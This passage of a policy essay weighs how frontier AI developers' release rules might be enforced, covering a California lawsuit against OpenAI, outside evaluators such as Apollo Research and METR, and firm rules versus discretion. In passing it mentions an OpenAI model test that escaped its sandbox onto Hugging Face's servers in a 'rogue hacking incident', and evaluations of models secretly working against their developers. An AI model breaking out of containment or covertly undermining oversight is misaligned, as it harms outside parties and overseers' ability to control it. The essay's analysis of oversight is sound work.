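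The proposals of late 2026 go further. On 1 December, InfoCom reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, hours after Dario Amodei of Anthropic put forward legislative proposals on the pace of development. Under the OpenAI proposal, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. OpenAI argued that with common standards, developers would no longer be at a competitive disadvantage for taking precautions. It cited its own pause, which it had made without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards. The proposal resembles the bargain between two parties that both give up censorship, and it is a good answer to Seip. OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits.

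OpenAI's choice of measure deserves suspicion, though. It wants to set the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between labs and miss the gains from having models reason step by step. A developer that improves its models mostly through such reasoning would reach the limits later than one that improves them through better prediction. OpenAI credited advances in reasoning for much of its recent progress when it revised its framework in 2025. Its published values also come from internal code that outsiders can't check. None of this shows bad faith, but OpenAI would sacrifice little by accepting a limit that it can reach after its competitors do.

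The public exposed to the risk is in the worst position. A release rule doesn't restrict people outside the company, but it determines how much risk they have to live with. OpenAI ran a test that ended on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had no say in how the test was run. Unlike a customer, Hugging Face couldn't avoid the danger by choosing another supplier.

People in that position can go to court. California is suing OpenAI, alleging that it is a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Associated Press reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state also wants 2,500 dollars for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents Bonta has mentioned as one violation, the total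 would be 200,000 dollars. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, so the court order and the claim on profits are far more serious.

Bonta also argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, a voluntary release rule will become partly enforceable, because a company that publishes one and ignores it will risk a lawsuit. That would strengthen existing promises, but it would also give lawyers a reason to advise companies to make no new ones, or to make them too vague to break. Laws that require every developer to publish a rule prevent companies from staying silent, but they don't prevent vague rules.

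The sixth condition is therefore met for employees and mostly met for customers. Whether it is met for rivals depends on laws that are still changing. It is not met for the public, and this is the most certain of the four conclusions.

### Reports and outside evaluators

Limiting developers' choices would be unnecessary if publicity were enough to keep them careful. The main milder measures are risk reports and outside evaluations, which make a bad decision embarrassing but leave the decision to people who have the latest information.

 

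ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November, in the week California filed its lawsuit, OpenAI named four organisations to be given access to its labs. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so they are not purely voluntary.

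These evaluators will have access to unreleased models, training data and staff, the areas where the problems of 2026 arose. Such evaluators might have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its runs. But an evaluator who finds a problem can only report it, and OpenAI decides what to do next. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold for automated research shows that an outside opinion can put pressure on a company, and also how much the company can remove from the published version.

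Milder means should be tried first only where their failure would do little harm. So the seventh condition is probably met for the most dangerous models, such as those that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not yet for other models. Both judgments are tentative, because nobody has seen how a developer behaves after a year of close outside evaluation.

### Firm rules or discretion

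Release rules may be an exception to the usual argument for discretion, which is that people who decide later know more. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and for that reason it wants the criteria for passing its first proposed limit to focus on monitoring. A manager in 2028 will know more about what models can do than someone writing a rule today. The best case for firm rules is that she may still know less about what her own models are doing, that she will be under at least as much pressure to launch, and that most of the damage from a mistake will fall on people outside her company.

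The best case for discretion is what OpenAI did after July. It cut its training clusters off from the internet, extended monitoring to all internal uses of models with tools, and built a system that IT之家 says can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. None of these measures was in the framework. People devised them in response to events, and a developer that had kept strictly to its 2025 rule would have done less. A strict rule tied to the wrong threshold might also have stopped useful safety work without changing the tests.

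The two cases can be partly reconciled, because commercial pressure is likely to make a developer resume work too soon but unlikely to make it stop too often. There is therefore little reason to restrict its freedom to stop. A rule could leave the decision to pause with the company and require an outsider's agreement before work resumes.

The rule could also apply to a step in the work, so that it wouldn't depend on anyone's estimate of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that it is still far from that standard. If such a requirement had applied to tests as well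 as training in July, someone would have had to explain in writing why the sandbox would hold.
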